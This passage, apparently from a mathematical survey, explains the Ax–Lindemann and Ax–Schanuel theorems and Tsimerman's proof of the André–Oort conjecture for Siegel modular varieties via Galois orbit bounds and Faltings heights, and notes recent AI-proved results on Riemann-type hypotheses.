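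Neither obstacle remains for this problem. Gal Binyamini made the counting theorem effective for all the sets that André–Oort requires, and in October 2026 OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Pila notes that this excludes Landau–Siegel zeros and makes the class number bound effective. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In November, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) went further and proved the extended hypothesis for totally real fields and every CM field, including all imaginary quadratic fields.

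### The two inputs for other Shimura varieties

Emmanuel Ullmo worked out the conditions the method requires for an arbitrary Shimura variety $S$. Two of them are that the map from the symmetric domain to $S$ must be definable on a suitable fundamental domain, and that the height of a special point's preimage there must be at most a power of the point's complexity $\Delta$. For products of modular curves, both conditions follow from the classical theory of $j$. Pila describes the other two conditions as the essential tasks.

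One is a transcendence theorem of Ax–Lindemann type, which has to show that algebraic pieces of the preimage of $V$ arise only from weakly special subvarieties of $V$. These include the special subvarieties, but also curves such as a vertical line over a $j$-invariant without CM. A weakly special subvariety that contains a special point is itself special, so the non-special ones do not affect the argument.

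The other is a lower bound on Galois orbits. A special point of complexity $\Delta$ must have at least $c\Delta^\delta$ conjugates, for some positive $c$ and $\delta$ that depend only on $S$. On $\mathcal{A}_1$, Siegel's theorem gives this bound for any $\delta$ below $\tfrac12$. For higher-dimensional abelian varieties, the conjugates of a CM point correspond only to the image of a map between class groups, which could be much smaller than the full class group.

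## The Ax–Lindemann and Ax–Schanuel theorems

The counting method needs a transcendence theorem that goes back to a result about numbers. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that $e^\alpha$ is transcendental (not algebraic) for every non-zero algebraic number $\alpha$. Since $e^{\pi i}=-1$ is algebraic, $\pi i$ is not, so $\pi$ is transcendental. Ax–Lindemann theorems are analogues of Lindemann's theorem for functions, and Ax–Schanuel theorems strengthen them. Tsimerman and his co-authors proved theorems of both types for Shimura varieties and then extended Ax–Schanuel to period maps.

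### From numbers to functions

Complex numbers are algebraically independent if no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at them. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, $e^{\alpha_1},\dots,e^{\alpha_n}$ are algebraically independent whenever $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ are algebraic and linearly independent over $\mathbb{Q}$. Linear independence is necessary because if, for example, $\alpha_2=2\alpha_1$, then $e^{\alpha_2}=(e^{\alpha_1})^2$.

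In the 1960s Stephen Schanuel proposed a statement that covers all complex exponents. The transcendence degree of a field is the largest number of algebraically independent elements in it. Schanuel's conjecture is that if $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are linearly independent over $\mathbb{Q}$, then

$$\operatorname{tr.deg}\,\mathbb{Q}(z_1,\dots,z_n,e^{z_1},\dots,e^{z_n})\;\geq\;n.$$

For algebraic $z_i$, this is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. The case $z_1=1$, $z_2=\pi i$ would imply that $e$ and $\pi$ are algebraically independent. The case where the $z_i$ are logarithms of distinct primes would imply that $\ln 2,\ln 3,\ln 5,\dots$ are algebraically independent. Number theorists still use this last consequence as a hypothesis, for example in *Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026).

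James Ax proved the version for functions in 1971. It has a geometric form. Let $D$ be the graph of the map

$$(z_1,\dots,z_n)\mapsto(w_1,\dots,w_n)=(e^{z_1},\dots,e^{z_n}).$$

It has dimension $n$ and sits in a space of dimension $2n$, so one expects an algebraic variety $V$ in that space to meet it in dimension $\dim V-n$. The Ax–Schanuel theorem states that every component $U$ of $V\cap D$ satisfies

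$$\dim V\;\geq\;\dim U+n,$$

unless the projection of $U$ to the $z$-coordinates lies in a translate of a proper rational subspace (one defined by linear equations with rational coefficients). So an intersection can be larger than expected only if the exponents satisfy a linear relation over $\mathbb{Q}$, up to a constant.

Take $n=2$, and let $V$ be the surface $z_2=2z_1$, $w_2=w_1^2$. Then $V$ meets the graph in the whole curve $(z,2z,e^z,e^{2z})$, although two surfaces in a four-dimensional space would normally meet in isolated points. The inequality fails, since $2<1+2$, but the exception applies because the curve projects to the rational line $z_2=2z_1$.

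Now suppose the first equation is $z_2=\sqrt2\,z_1$ instead. On the graph, the second equation becomes $e^{\sqrt2z}=e^{2z}$, whose solutions $z=2\pi ik/(2-\sqrt2)$, with $k$ a whole number, are isolated points. Any solutions are still isolated if another polynomial equation in $z_1,w_1,w_2$ replaces $w_2=w_1^2$. The theorem rules out a curve in the intersection, because the curve would violate the inequality and the line $z_2=\sqrt2\,z_1$ lies in no translate of a rational line. So the functions $z$, $e^z$ and $e^{\sqrt2z}$ satisfy no polynomial relation.

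Ax–Lindemann is a special case. Suppose that the exponential maps an algebraic variety $W\subset\mathbb{C}^n$ into a proper subvariety $Y$ of $(\mathbb{C}^\times)^n$, the space of $n$-tuples of non-zero complex numbers. Then $W\times Y$ meets the graph in a copy of $W$. If $W$ did not lie in a translate of a proper rational subspace, the inequality would give $\dim W+\dim Y\geq\dim W+n$, which is false because $\dim Y<n$. So $W$ lies in such a translate. The full theorem adds that the exponential maps some such translate $L$ containing $W$ into $Y$. This is why every semialgebraic arc in the roots-of-unity problem had to lie on a line $ms+nt=c$.

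Functions, unlike numbers, can be differentiated and followed around loops. The logarithm gains $2\pi i$ each time its argument circles 0, so it has infinitely many values at each point, whereas an algebraic function has finitely many. Litt (2026), in *Irrationality and differential equations*, explains that for the linear differential equations that periods satisfy, all solutions are algebraic if and only if loops produce only finitely many changes of basis. In the Legendre family, repeated loops around 0 turn $\tau$ into $\tau+2$, $\tau+4$ and so on, so the periods cannot all be algebraic functions of $t$. The criterion fails for $f'=f$, which has a worse kind of singularity at infinity. The exponential solves this equation and has only one value at each point, but it is transcendental.

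### Shimura varieties and period maps

For a Shimura variety $S$, the quotient map $u:\Omega\to S$ from its symmetric domain replaces the exponential. The domain is an open part of an algebraic variety. For instance, $\mathbb{H}_g$, the domain of $\mathcal{A}_g$, is open in the space of symmetric $g\times g$ matrices. An algebraic subvariety of $\Omega$ is a connected piece of an algebraic variety that lies in $\Omega$. Since $u$ is transcendental, the image of such a subvariety is usually not algebraic. The exceptions are the weakly special subvarieties, which are algebraic both in $S$ and in $\Omega$ and play the role that translates of rational subspaces play for the exponential.

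The line $\tau_2=2\tau_1$ in $\mathbb{H}\times\mathbb{H}$ maps to a modular curve in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$, so $j(\tau)$ and $j(2\tau)$ satisfy a polynomial equation of degree 3 in each. The image of the line $\tau_2=\sqrt2\,\tau_1$ is Zariski dense, so no polynomial equation relates $j(\tau)$ to $j(\sqrt2\,\tau)$.

Pila had proved Ax–Lindemann for products of modular curves, and Ullmo and Yafaev (2012) proved it for compact Shimura varieties in *Hyperbolic Ax-Lindemann theorem in the cocompact case*. The spaces $\mathcal{A}_g$ are not compact, and a fundamental domain in $\mathbb{H}_g$ is unbounded. Pila and Tsimerman (2012) overcame this in *Ax-Lindemann for $\mathcal{A}_g$* by estimating the volumes of curves, both inside the fundamental domain and near the boundary of $\mathbb{H}_g$. Their theorem, published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2014, states that if $u$ maps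 an algebraic subvariety $W$ of $\mathbb{H}_g$ into an algebraic subvariety $V$ of $\mathcal{A}_g$, then $W$ lies in a weakly special subvariety that $u$ also maps into $V$.

In *The Hyperbolic Ax-Lindemann-Weierstrass conjecture* (2013, published 2016), Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev extended the theorem to all Shimura varieties. They also proved that $u$ is definable on a fundamental domain, which is another of Ullmo's conditions for the counting method.

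The full Ax–Schanuel theorem followed from Mok, Pila and Tsimerman (2017), in *Ax-Schanuel for Shimura varieties*, published in 2019. Let $D\subset\Omega\times S$ now be the graph of $u$, let $W$ be an algebraic subvariety of $\Omega\times S$, and let $U$ be a component of $W\cap D$. Then

$$\dim W\;\geq\;\dim U+\dim S,$$

unless the projection of $U$ to $S$ lies in a proper weakly special subvariety. Taking $W$ to be a product gives Ax–Lindemann, just as for the exponential.

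Mok and colleagues also proved a version that includes derivatives. The modular functions on $\Omega$ (those that come from algebraic functions on $S$) and their derivatives generate a field whose transcendence degree equals the dimension of the symmetry group $G$ of $\Omega$. For $j$ this dimension is 3, so $j$, $j'$ and $j''$ are algebraically independent, and $j'''$ is algebraic over the field they generate. For $\mathcal{A}_2$ the dimension is 10.

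The Zilber–Pink conjecture on unlikely intersections, unlike André–Oort, requires Ax–Schanuel, which plays the role that Ax–Lindemann plays in André–Oort. Pila lists several other uses, including proofs that integer points on certain moduli spaces are sparse and the determination of the largest dimension of a compact subvariety of $\mathcal{A}_g$. Ax–Schanuel theorems also help to control the Betti map, which records the real coordinates of a point in a varying abelian variety. Uniform bounds for the number of rational points on curves depend on that control.

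Benjamin Bakker and Tsimerman carried Ax–Schanuel over to variations of Hodge structure in a paper in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 2019. Here there is generally no map from a domain down to an algebraic variety. Instead the period map goes from the base $X$ of a family to a quotient of a period domain $P$, so one uses its many-valued graph in $X\times P$. If $V$ is an algebraic variety in $X\times P$ and $U$ is a component of its intersection with this graph, then

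$$\dim V\;\geq\;\dim U+\dim P,$$

unless the projection of $U$ to $X$ lies in a proper "weak Mumford–Tate subvariety", the analogue of a weakly special subvariety. (One first shrinks $P$ as far as the symmetries of the family allow.)

For the Legendre family, $X$ is the $t$-line without 0 and 1, and $P=\mathbb{H}$. If $\tau(t)$ were an algebraic function, an algebraic curve $V$ would contain a piece of the graph, and the inequality would become $1\geq1+1$, which is false. The exception cannot apply because the proper subvarieties here are points, so $\tau(t)$ is transcendental. In higher dimensions, the theorem helps describe where in a family unexpected Hodge classes can occur. Hodge classes are the cohomology classes that, according to the Hodge conjecture, come from algebraic subvarieties.

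### How the proof works

Before the Shimura case was proved, Tsimerman used o-minimality to give a new proof of Ax's theorem. Mok and colleagues follow the same plan and argue by contradiction. Suppose that $U$ is a component of $W\cap D$ with $\dim W<\dim U+\dim S$, and that the projection of $U$ lies in no proper weakly special subvariety. Among all such pairs $(U,W)$, choose one that minimizes $\dim W-\dim U$ and, subject to that, maximizes $\dim U$. Write $S=\Gamma\backslash\Omega$, where $\Gamma$ is a group of integer matrices in $G$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a fundamental domain on which $u$ is definable.

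The copies $\gamma\mathcal{F}$, for $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$, tile $\Omega$ and cut $U$ into pieces. Since $u(\gamma z)=u(z)$, the graph does not change when $\gamma$ acts on $\Omega$. So if $U$ crosses $\gamma\mathcal{F}$, then $\gamma^{-1}$ moves that piece of $U$ back over $\mathcal{F}$, where it lies in the intersection of $\gamma^{-1}W$ with the graph. Let $I$ be the set of real matrices $g$ in $G$ for which $gW$ meets the graph over $\mathcal{F}$ in a set of dimension $\dim U$. This set is definable, and it contains the integer matrix $\gamma^{-1}$ for every copy $\gamma\mathcal{F}$ that $U$ crosses.

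Definability gives a single upper bound for the volumes of all the pieces over $\mathcal{F}$. Since $\Omega$ is negatively curved, a theorem of Jun-Muk Hwang and Wing-Keung To shows that the volume of $U$ within distance $R$ of one of its points grows at least exponentially with $R$. So the number of copies of $\mathcal{F}$ that $U$ crosses within that distance must also grow at least exponentially.

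The volume has to grow exponentially, because the entries of the matrices $\gamma$ can also grow exponentially with distance. In the upper half-plane, for example, the usual fundamental domain has hyperbolic area $\pi/3$, and a disc of radius 10 has the area of about 66,000 such domains. The integer matrices that move the centre $i$ to a point of this disc have entries of absolute value at most $T=148$. A disc of radius 20 has the area of about 1.46 billion domains, and $T$ is about 22,000. In both cases the number of domains is close to $3T^2$. For a general $U$ the exponent may be smaller, but $I$ still contains at least $T^\delta$ integer matrices of height at most $T$, for some fixed $\delta>0$ and arbitrarily large $T$. If the volume grew only like a power of $R$, the estimate would give only a power of $\log T$, which is too few matrices for the next step.

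By the Pila–Wilkie theorem, $I$ then contains a real algebraic curve $C$ that passes through at least two integer matrices. Suppose first that the variety $cW$ varies as $c$ runs along $C$. If every $cW$ contains $U$, the intersection of two distinct ones also contains $U$ but has smaller dimension than $W$, which contradicts the choice of $\dim W-\dim U$. If some $cW$ does not contain $U$, they sweep out a variety of dimension $\dim W+1$, which meets the graph in dimension $\dim U+1$. The difference between the dimensions is unchanged, but the intersection has larger dimension than $U$, which contradicts the choice of $\dim U$.

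So $cW$ is the same for every $c$ on $C$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two integer matrices, then $c_1^{-1}c_2$ maps $W$ to itself. We may assume that the identity is the only element of finite order in $\Gamma$, so the powers of this matrix give infinitely many symmetries of $W$. The smallest algebraic group containing them therefore has positive dimension.

It remains to show that $W$ cannot have so many symmetries. The paper's main new idea is to consider not just $W$ but the family of all varieties of the same type that meet the graph in dimension at least $\dim U$. The points of these intersections form a closed analytic set that is invariant under $\Gamma$ and definable over $\mathcal{F}$. Ya'acov Peterzil and Sergei Starchenko had proved that a definable closed analytic subset of an algebraic variety is algebraic. The image of the set in $S\times S$ is therefore algebraic.

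Loops in this algebraic image give elements of $\Gamma$ that permute the varieties of the family. By a theorem of Pierre Deligne and André, these elements are Zariski-dense in $G$. All typical members of the family have the same symmetry group in $\Gamma$, and one may assume that $W$ is typical. Conjugation by the elements from loops therefore preserves this symmetry group. Because those elements are Zariski-dense, the positive-dimensional group that the symmetry group generates is normal in $G$.

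For $\mathcal{A}_g$, the group $G$ is the symplectic group, whose only normal subgroup of positive dimension is $G$ itself, so $W=\Omega\times Y$ for some subvariety $Y$ of $S$. Then $W$ meets the graph in a copy of the preimage of $Y$, so $\dim U=\dim Y$ and $\dim W=\dim S+\dim U$, contrary to the assumption. For other Shimura varieties, the normal subgroup may correspond to only one factor of $\Omega$. Since $W$ contains that factor in full, one can remove it and induct on $\dim\Omega$.

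Bakker and Tsimerman used the same strategy for period maps, where it was much harder to find a suitable fundamental set, prove definability and establish the volume bound. A general period domain is negatively curved only in certain directions, but the image of a period map is always tangent to those directions.

*A differential approach to Ax-Schanuel, I* (Blázquez-Sanz, Casale, Freitag and colleagues, 2021) reproves the theorem for Shimura varieties without point counting, using the differential equations that the quotient map satisfies. The same method covers the quotient maps of many discrete groups on $\mathbb{H}$ that have no arithmetic origin. Pila considers this method more natural and more general than point counting, which it has since replaced in proofs of this kind.

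### What remains open for numbers

The functions $z$, $e^z$ and $e^{\sqrt2z}$ are algebraically independent, but their values at $z=\ln2$ are algebraically dependent because the second value is 2. Schanuel's conjecture, applied to $\ln2$ and $\sqrt2\ln2$, implies that the other two values, $\ln2$ and $2^{\sqrt2}$, are algebraically independent. The classical theorems prove only that each is transcendental, Lindemann's theorem for $\ln2$ and the Gelfond–Schneider theorem for $2^{\sqrt2}$.

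According to Kapulkin and Kershaw's *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), OpenAI had released 722 AI-written papers with solutions to 372 open problems by October 2026. But in November Pila still described Schanuel's conjecture as open for every $n\geq2$. The case $n=1$ is Lindemann's theorem. Also in November, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) assumed the conjecture to settle a question about exponential polynomials, which are sums of terms such as $z^2e^{3z}$. It showed that, under this assumption, if two exponential polynomials have infinitely many common zeros, there is a third that vanishes exactly at those zeros.

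The Grothendieck period conjecture is the corresponding statement for periods. It predicts that the only polynomial relations among the periods of a variety defined over the algebraic numbers are those that come from geometry. In Litt's form, the conjecture is that the transcendence degree of the field generated by the periods equals the dimension of the variety's motivic Galois group, a symmetry group attached to the variety. An elliptic curve has four basic periods, the integrals of two differentials around two loops. If the curve has no CM, the group should have dimension 4, so the four periods should be algebraically independent.

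With CM there are additional relations. On the Legendre curve with $t=\tfrac12$, one period of $dx/y$ is $i$ times the other, and the predicted transcendence degree falls to 2. Gregory Chudnovsky proved the CM case in the 1970s, but the conjecture remains open without CM. *Algebraic independence of the exponential and Weierstrass $\wp$-functions* (2026) proves that certain values of $e^z$ and of the elliptic function $\wp$ at algebraic numbers are algebraically independent when the elliptic curve has CM. The proof would extend to other curves if the result for $\wp$ alone were known for them.

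Maxim Kontsevich and Don Zagier made a related conjecture about all integrals of algebraic functions over regions defined by polynomial inequalities, where the functions and inequalities have rational coefficients. Simpson describes it as the conjecture that every identity between such integrals follows from addition, changes of variables and Stokes' formula.

For functions, Bakker and Tsimerman proved a version of the period conjecture in 2025. It concerns the periods of a whole family as functions on the base. For individual numbers, even irrationality can be very hard to prove. One example is the period

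$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{ds\,dt}{1+st+s^2t^2}=\frac1{1^2}-\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{4^2}-\frac1{5^2}+\cdots,$$

which Frank Calegari, Vesselin Dimitrov and Yunqing Tang proved irrational in 2024. Litt explains how they did it. If the number were rational, there would be 14 linearly independent functions with power series whose denominators grow slowly. Their bound on the number of such functions is 13.9938.

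## The André–Oort conjecture for Siegel modular varieties

After Pila and Tsimerman proved Ax–Lindemann for $\mathcal{A}_g$ in 2012, the counting method still required a lower bound on the size of the Galois orbits of CM points. Tsimerman proved such a bound in 2015 by studying the heights of abelian varieties, and this completed the proof of the André–Oort conjecture for $\mathcal{A}_g$ for every $g$.

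### The conjecture

Yves André posed the problem in 1989 for curves in Shimura varieties, and Frans Oort posed it in 1995 for subvarieties of $\mathcal{A}_g$ of any dimension. As Pila notes, the model was the Manin–Mumford conjecture, with special points in place of torsion points. The combined conjecture is that an irreducible subvariety $V$ of a Shimura variety is special if and only if the special points in $V$ are Zariski-dense in $V$.

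Every special subvariety has a dense set of special points, which is the classical direction of the conjecture. The hard direction is showing that no other subvariety does. In *A proof of the André-Oort conjecture for A_g*, Tsimerman (2015) uses the equivalent statement that every subvariety contains only finitely many maximal special subvarieties.

Besides the surface of products of two elliptic curves, $\mathcal{A}_2$ contains a special surface for each real quadratic field, such as $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$. Its points represent abelian varieties on which the integers of that field act. If a surface $V$ in $\mathcal{A}_2$ is not special, the conjecture implies that all but finitely many of its CM points lie on finitely many special curves. If $V$ also contains no special curve, it has only finitely many CM points.

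### The route through the generalised Riemann hypothesis

In the 1990s Edixhoven found an approach that compares a variety with its images under isogenies instead of counting rational points. An isogeny is a surjective map between abelian varieties with finite kernel, and its degree is the number of points in the kernel.

Let $V$ be the line $y=x+1$ in $\mathcal{A}_1\times\mathcal{A}_1$. Suppose it contains a point $(x,y)$ for which both elliptic curves have CM by all the integers of an imaginary quadratic field of discriminant $-\Delta$. Choose a prime $p$ that splits in this field, meaning that the ideal of multiples of $p$ is a product of two different prime ideals. (In $\mathbb{Q}(i)$, 5 splits because $5=(2+i)(2-i)$.) Some Galois symmetry $\sigma$ takes each of the two elliptic curves to one related to it by an isogeny of degree $p$, by the theory of complex multiplication. Since the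 equation of $V$ has rational coefficients, $(\sigma(x),\sigma(y))$ is also on $V$.

Let $T_p(V)$ be the curve of all pairs obtained from points of $V$ by replacing each elliptic curve with one related to it by an isogeny of degree $p$. Then $(x,y)$ and all its conjugates lie on both $V$ and $T_p(V)$. But $V$ and $T_p(V)$ have at most $2(p+1)^2$ common points, unless $V$ lies inside $T_p(V)$. The point has at least about $\Delta^{1/2}$ conjugates. If $p$ is somewhat smaller than $\Delta^{1/4}$, this exceeds the bound, so $V$ must lie inside $T_p(V)$. Edixhoven showed that for large $p$ this happens only when $V$ is special.

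The argument therefore needs a small split prime, and the known unconditional results fall just short of giving one small enough. Paul Pollack's theorem gives a split prime below roughly $\Delta^{1/4+\varepsilon}$ (recalled in Frei, Sofos and Widmer, *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups*, 2026). The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) would give one of size about $(\log\Delta)^2$, which is far smaller than any positive power of $\Delta$.

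For a number field $K$, the hypothesis concerns the Dedekind zeta function

$$\zeta_K(s)=\sum_{I}\frac{1}{N(I)^s},$$

where $I$ runs over the non-zero ideals of the ring of integers and $N(I)$ is the norm of $I$, the number of residue classes modulo $I$. The sum converges when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the function extends to the rest of the plane. GRH for $K$ is the statement that all zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly $\tfrac12$.

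In papers from 2014, Bruno Klingler, Ullmo and Andrei Yafaev extended Edixhoven's approach to all Shimura varieties, assuming GRH for CM fields. A CM field is a field $E=E_0(\sqrt{-a})$, where $E_0$ is totally real (all its embeddings in $\mathbb{C}$ are real) and $a\in E_0$ is positive under every embedding. Imaginary quadratic fields are the case $E_0=\mathbb{Q}$. The isogeny argument works when Galois orbits are large. Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev handled special subvarieties of positive dimension whose Galois orbits stay small with equidistribution theorems, which describe how a sequence of special subvarieties spreads out inside a larger one.

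### Galois orbits and maps between class groups

Both approaches depend on a lower bound that Edixhoven proposed. Let $x$ be a CM point of $\mathcal{A}_g$, and let $R_x$ be the centre of the ring of self-maps of its abelian variety. The bound is

$$\#\{\text{conjugates of }x\}\;\geq\;c\,|\mathrm{Disc}(R_x)|^{\delta},$$

where $c$ and $\delta$ are positive and depend only on $g$. Edixhoven proved it for $g=2$.

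For $g=1$, it follows from Siegel's theorem on class numbers. In higher dimensions, let $E$ be a CM field of degree $2g$. Its embeddings in $\mathbb{C}$ form $g$ complex-conjugate pairs, and a CM type $\Phi$ is a choice of one embedding from each pair. The chosen embeddings map each ideal $I$ of the ring of integers $\mathcal{O}_E$ to a lattice $\Phi(I)$ in $\mathbb{C}^g$, and $\mathbb{C}^g/\Phi(I)$ is an abelian variety with CM by $\mathcal{O}_E$. Ideals in the same class give isomorphic abelian varieties, so the number of these varieties for each $\Phi$, up to isomorphism, is the class number of $E$.

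The Galois symmetries permute these abelian varieties by multiplying $I$ by other ideals, but not every ideal class can occur as a multiplier. The available classes are essentially those in the image of a map

$$\mathrm{Cl}(E^*)\to\mathrm{Cl}(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Cl}$ denotes the class group and $E^*$ is a second CM field that $E$ and $\Phi$ determine. For $g=1$ the two fields are equal and the image is everything. For larger $g$, both class groups might be large and the image small.

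Tsimerman (2011), in *Brauer-Siegel for Arithmetic Tori and lower bounds for Galois orbits*, attacked the map directly. This work dates from the year he finished his doctorate, and it appeared in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2012. An algebraic torus is an algebraic group that becomes a product of copies of $\mathbb{C}^\times$ over the complex numbers. Such a group $T$ has a class number $h_T$, and Jih-Min Shyr had proved that

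$$h_T\,R_T=\rho_T\,w_T\,\tau_T\,|D_T|^{1/2}.$$

Here $R_T$ measures the size of the units, $w_T$ counts roots of unity, $\rho_T$ is a value of an $L$-function, $\tau_T$ is a volume called the Tamagawa number, and $D_T$ is a discriminant. Tsimerman proved that $\rho_T$, $w_T$ and $\tau_T$ are negligible, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ they lie between $D^{-\varepsilon}$ and $D^{\varepsilon}$ up to constants, where $D$ is the discriminant of the smallest field over which $T$ becomes a product. For the tori that arise from CM points, $R_T=1$, so the class number is about $|D_T|^{1/2}$.

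The image of a map between class groups is harder to control. If a map of tori $S\to T$ has an inverse up to multiplication by $n$, then the image of the class group of $S$ contains every $n$-th power in the class group of $T$. The image could still be tiny if most elements of the class group of $T$ have trivial $n$-th power, and good bounds on the number of such elements are very hard to prove. Tsimerman avoided some of this difficulty by showing that an exact sequence of tori gives a sequence of class groups that is exact up to negligible factors. How much of the difficulty this avoids depends on how the Galois group permutes the embeddings of $E$ and which of them belong to $\Phi$.

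His analysis of these possibilities gave the bound for all $g\leq6$. Ullmo and Yafaev had independently reached $g\leq3$ by similar methods. According to Pila, the method stopped at $g=6$ because the combinatorial analysis becomes more complex as $g$ grows. The Galois group of the normal closure of $E$ (the smallest Galois extension of $\mathbb{Q}$ containing $E$) can have order up to $2^g g!$, which is 46,080 for $g=6$ and 645,120 for $g=7$. Ziyang Gao, in *Towards the André-Oort conjecture for mixed Shimura varieties* (2013), still gave $g\leq6$ as the best unconditional result.

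Tsimerman proved two further results for all $g$. GRH for CM fields implies the bound in every dimension. It also holds without GRH when the Galois group has the maximal order $2^g g!$. Ching-Li Chai and Oort call these Weyl CM points. If $E$ is the CM field of such a point and the ring of self-maps is all of $\mathcal{O}_E$, the number of conjugates is

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{Disc}\,E}{\mathrm{Disc}\,E_0}\right|^{1/2+o(1)},$$

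where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as the discriminant of $E$ grows.

### Faltings heights

A question from Pila led Tsimerman to a different approach. Pila also pointed him towards a conjecture of Pierre Colmez about the height that Gerd Faltings introduced in his proof of the Mordell conjecture.

Let $A$ be an abelian variety of dimension $g$ over a number field $K$. Up to scaling, $A$ has a single holomorphic $g$-form $\omega$. (On an elliptic curve this is $dx/y$.) Arithmetic fixes the scale: after enlarging $K$ if necessary, one can choose $\omega$ to generate the forms that are integral at every prime. The Faltings height is then

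$$h_{\mathrm{Fal}}(A)=-\frac{1}{2[K:\mathbb{Q}]}\sum_{\sigma:K\to\mathbb{C}}\log\left|\int_{A_\sigma(\mathbb{C})}\omega\wedge\overline{\omega}\right|,$$

where $A_\sigma$ is the complex abelian variety that the embedding $\sigma$ gives. A large height means that the volumes are small on average.

For CM elliptic curves one can see directly how the height is related to the number of conjugates. A conjugate with lattice $\mathbb{Z}+\mathbb{Z}\tau$, where $\tau$ is in the usual fundamental domain, contributes approximately

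$$\frac{\pi}{6}\operatorname{Im}\tau-\frac12\log\operatorname{Im}\tau-2.184,$$

and the height is the average of these contributions. The field of discriminant $-67$ has class number 1, so its elliptic curve has no other conjugates. There $\operatorname{Im}\tau=\sqrt{67}/2\approx4.09$ and the height is about $-0.75$. The field of discriminant $-71$ has class number 7. Its seven conjugates have $\operatorname{Im}\tau=\sqrt{71}/2a$ with $a=1,2,2,3,3,4,4$. The conjugate with $a=1$ contributes $-0.70$, but the other six contribute less, and the average is about $-1.45$.

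For discriminant $-\Delta$, the lattice $\mathcal{O}_E$ contributes about $\pi\sqrt\Delta/12$, and no contribution is below $-1.7$. If there are only a few conjugates, the average must be large, so an upper bound on the height gives a lower bound on the number of conjugates. In higher dimensions, Tsimerman drew the same conclusion from a theorem on isogenies.

### Colmez's formula and its average

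Colmez proved that all abelian varieties with CM by $\mathcal{O}_E$ and type $\Phi$ have the same Faltings height, written $h(E,\Phi)$. He conjectured in 1993 that

$$h(E,\Phi)=\sum_\rho a_\rho(\Phi)\left(\log f_\rho+\frac{L'(0,\rho)}{L(0,\rho)}\right),$$

up to a constant that depends on how one normalises the height. The sum is over certain representations $\rho$ of the Galois group of the normal closure of $E$. Each has an $L$-function $L(s,\rho)$ and a conductor $f_\rho$, a whole number that measures ramification. The rational coefficients $a_\rho(\Phi)$ depend only on the Galois group and $\Phi$.

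In 2015 Xinyi Yuan and Shou-Wu Zhang announced a proof of the average of this formula over all $2^g$ CM types of $E$. Fabrizio Andreatta, Eyal Goren, Benjamin Howard and Keerthi Madapusi Pera proved it independently. Most of the $L$-functions cancel in the average, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{2^g}\sum_{\Phi}h(E,\Phi)=-\frac12\,\frac{L'(0,\eta)}{L(0,\eta)}-\frac14\log\left|\frac{\mathrm{Disc}\,E}{\mathrm{Disc}\,E_0}\right|-\frac g2\log2\pi,\qquad L(s,\eta)=\frac{\zeta_E(s)}{\zeta_{E_0}(s)}.$$

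We can check the formula for $\mathbb{Q}(i)$, where $L(0,\eta)=\tfrac12$ and $L'(0,\eta)\approx0.3916$. The right-hand side is about $-1.657$. The corresponding elliptic curve is $y^2=x^3-x$, and its correctly scaled form is $dx/(\sqrt2\,y)$. The period lattice of this form is a square grid with side about 3.708, and the integral is twice the area of a cell, about 27.50. The left-hand side is therefore $-\tfrac12\log 27.50\approx-1.657$, which matches the right-hand side.

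Tsimerman only needed to know that the right-hand side grows more slowly than any power of $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|$. The functional equation relates $L'/L$ at 0 to $L'/L$ at 1, with an error of at most a constant times $\log|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|$. Standard estimates bound $L'(1,\eta)$ above by $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{o(1)}$. The Brauer–Siegel theorem, which generalises Siegel's theorem to all number fields of a fixed degree, shows that $L(1,\eta)$ is at least $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{-o(1)}$. The average height is therefore at most $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{o(1)}$.

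Jean-Benoît Bost had proved that the Faltings height of a $g$-dimensional abelian variety is never below a constant that depends only on $g$, so very negative heights cannot cancel a very large one in the average. Since there are only $2^g$ types and the average is small, each height is also at most $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{o(1)}$.

### From small heights to large Galois orbits

Let $E$ be a CM field and $\Phi$ a primitive CM type, meaning one that does not come from a smaller CM field. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of abelian varieties with CM by $\mathcal{O}_E$ and type $\Phi$. They are all isogenous and have the same field of moduli, which is the field generated by the coordinates of the corresponding point in moduli space. The degree $d$ of this field is the size of the point's Galois orbit. Tsimerman proves that $d$ is large by comparing the number of members of $\mathcal{S}$ with the number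 that could be linked by isogenies of low degree.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ has as many members as the class group of $E$. By Brauer–Siegel, the class number of a number field times its regulator (a measure of the size of its units) is about the square root of the discriminant. The regulators of $E$ and $E_0$ are equal up to a bounded factor. Dividing one estimate by the other, and using $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|\geq|\mathrm{Disc}\,E_0|^2$, gives

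$$|\mathcal{S}|\;\geq\;\frac{|\mathrm{Cl}(E)|}{|\mathrm{Cl}(E_0)|}\;\geq\;|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{1/4-o(1)}.$$

Isogenies between members of $\mathcal{S}$ correspond to ideals of $\mathcal{O}_E$, with the degree of the isogeny equal to the norm of the ideal. There are only $n^{o(1)}$ ideals of norm $n$, so isogenies of degree at most $N$ from one member reach at most $N^{1+o(1)}$ members. For the field of discriminant $-71$, the smallest isogenies from the elliptic curve with lattice $\mathcal{O}_E$ to the other six have degrees 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. In general, $\mathcal{S}$ contains two members with no isogeny between them of degree less than $|\mathrm{Disc}\,E|^{1/4-o(1)}$.

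David Masser and Gisbert Wüstholz had proved an upper bound. If two isogenous abelian varieties $A$ and $B$ of dimension $g$ are defined over a number field $k$, there is an isogeny between them of degree at most

$$C_g\,\max\bigl(h_{\mathrm{Fal}}(A),[k:\mathbb{Q}]\bigr)^{c_g},$$

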